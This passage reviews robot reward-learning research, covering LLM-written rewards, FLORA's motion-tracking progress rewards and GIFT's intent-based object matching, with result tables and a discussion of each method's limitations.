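On a physical robot, Yang and colleagues only compared reward scores and did not train a policy. People steered the robot through 25 successes and 25 failures on each of three tasks. Rewards written with the map scored the success higher than the failure in 94.5% to 99.6% of success-failure pairs, compared with 47.9% to 62.5% for rewards written without it. A policy in training would fail in other ways, including by exploiting the reward.

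The paper uses "zero-shot" to mean writing rewards without further trials. The language model writes 16 candidates for each new task without feedback, but a user who wants the best one still has to train a policy on each. Building the map for the six-task test took 4,200 training runs. Eureka used about 80 runs per task in that comparison, so the map saves about 64 runs per new task. If all runs take the same amount of compute, the map would have to be used on about 66 new tasks to save as much compute as it took to build.

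The instruction to drop every term that doesn't affect the score could also remove terms that govern how the robot does the job. If the score counts only deliveries, a penalty for throwing the package may not affect the score, so the language model would leave it out.

### FLORA: tracking movement instead of appearance

The rewards above need exact positions from a simulator, or measurements that stand in for them. FLORA works from camera images and learns from five successful demonstrations of a task. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how FLORA avoids tying the reward to the look of the training scene.

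FLORA first finds the relevant objects, such as the gripper and the lid of a box, and tracks points on them in three dimensions. It expresses the points' positions relative to an object, so they change little when the whole scene moves across the table. A language model then writes a short program that measures progress from the points' movements, and an automatic search tunes the program's numbers. The search favours programs whose measure of progress rises steadily through the demonstrations and whose stages match labels from GPT-4.1.

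FLORA adds the measure of progress, as a potential, to a sparse reward for success. If the program misjudges progress in a new setting, training may slow down, but the sparse reward still determines the best policy. This protection requires a correct success signal in the new setting.

FLORA also gives a bonus for each milestone reached and keeps a record of the milestone, so that dropping an object at the last moment doesn't cancel the reward for lifting it. Xu and colleagues prove that this doesn't change which policy is best when the task continues indefinitely and rewards are discounted. The guarantee can fail if a time limit ends the run while the recorded milestones still have value.

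The simulation tests changed eight tasks in three ways and measured how well each reward ranked successful, partly successful and random runs. Rankings were compared with those from the simulator's own reward, and a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. ReWiND, the strongest of the other methods in most of these comparisons, was trained on the same demonstrations plus a large collection of robot data.

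| Change | FLORA | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Objects and gripper moved 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Camera turned 30 degrees | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Objects in new colours and sizes | 0.53 | 0.45 |

FLORA did better in every row, but it lost between a sixth and a third of its correlation when the scene changed. Besides comparing scores, Xu and colleagues trained policies on the transferred rewards, in two of the simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that had to open a hinged box. The table gives successes out of 20 after 30 minutes of training on the real arm.

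| Change to the real task | Sparse reward | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved 5 cm each way | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Box moved 10 cm each way | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned nearly 45 degrees | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

This is stronger evidence than the ranking scores because the transferred reward had to guide learning from start to finish. But it covers only one task, and the new boxes opened with the same hinge as the old one. Things changed mostly in appearance and position, and little in how they respond to the robot.

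A good score on successful runs can be misleading. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same tracked movements. The network's scores followed the progress of successful runs slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 against the program's 0.97, but the ranking score on mixed runs fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The network was trained on five successes and no failures, so it could fit the data simply by giving higher scores as time passed. The language model that wrote the program had the same data but could also draw on its own knowledge of what the task requires. When the objects were moved, the program's advantage in ranking shrank to 0.57 against 0.52.

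### GIFT: matching new objects by intent

A robot can't learn from tracking movement whether an object it has never seen belongs in the task. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses the example of a robot that has watched someone pack a paintbrush for an art class and now has to choose among new objects. A system that compares images may pick a dish scrubber because it looks like a paintbrush. One that compares names may pick a toothbrush, when the user would want the modelling clay.

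GIFT gives a language model the user's demonstrations alongside ordinary robot runs from the same scenes and prompts it to infer what purpose explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, such as clay, the model decides whether it serves that purpose. If it does, the robot scores the scene as though the clay were the paintbrush from training. If it doesn't, the object counts as a distraction. GIFT changes only the scene description that goes into the learned reward, so the reward itself stays the same.

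Amin and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, and on a real robot arm. It consistently did better than matching by image or by name, both in how often it won pairwise comparisons and in how accurately it matched new scenes to training scenes. Neither measure is the success rate of a policy trained on the transferred reward, so these results don't establish that a new agent could learn from that reward.

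The ambiguity at the fork also arises when the purpose is stated in words. A demonstration with a paintbrush fits "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" equally well, but the clay belongs only under the first. This kind of error is easier to catch than one inside a reward network because the user can read the inferred purpose and correct it before the robot acts. GIFT also leaves the robot's position and other measurements unchanged. If the clay is much heavier than the paintbrush or sticks to the gripper, treating it as a paintbrush gives the robot the right aim but no information about how its movement should differ.
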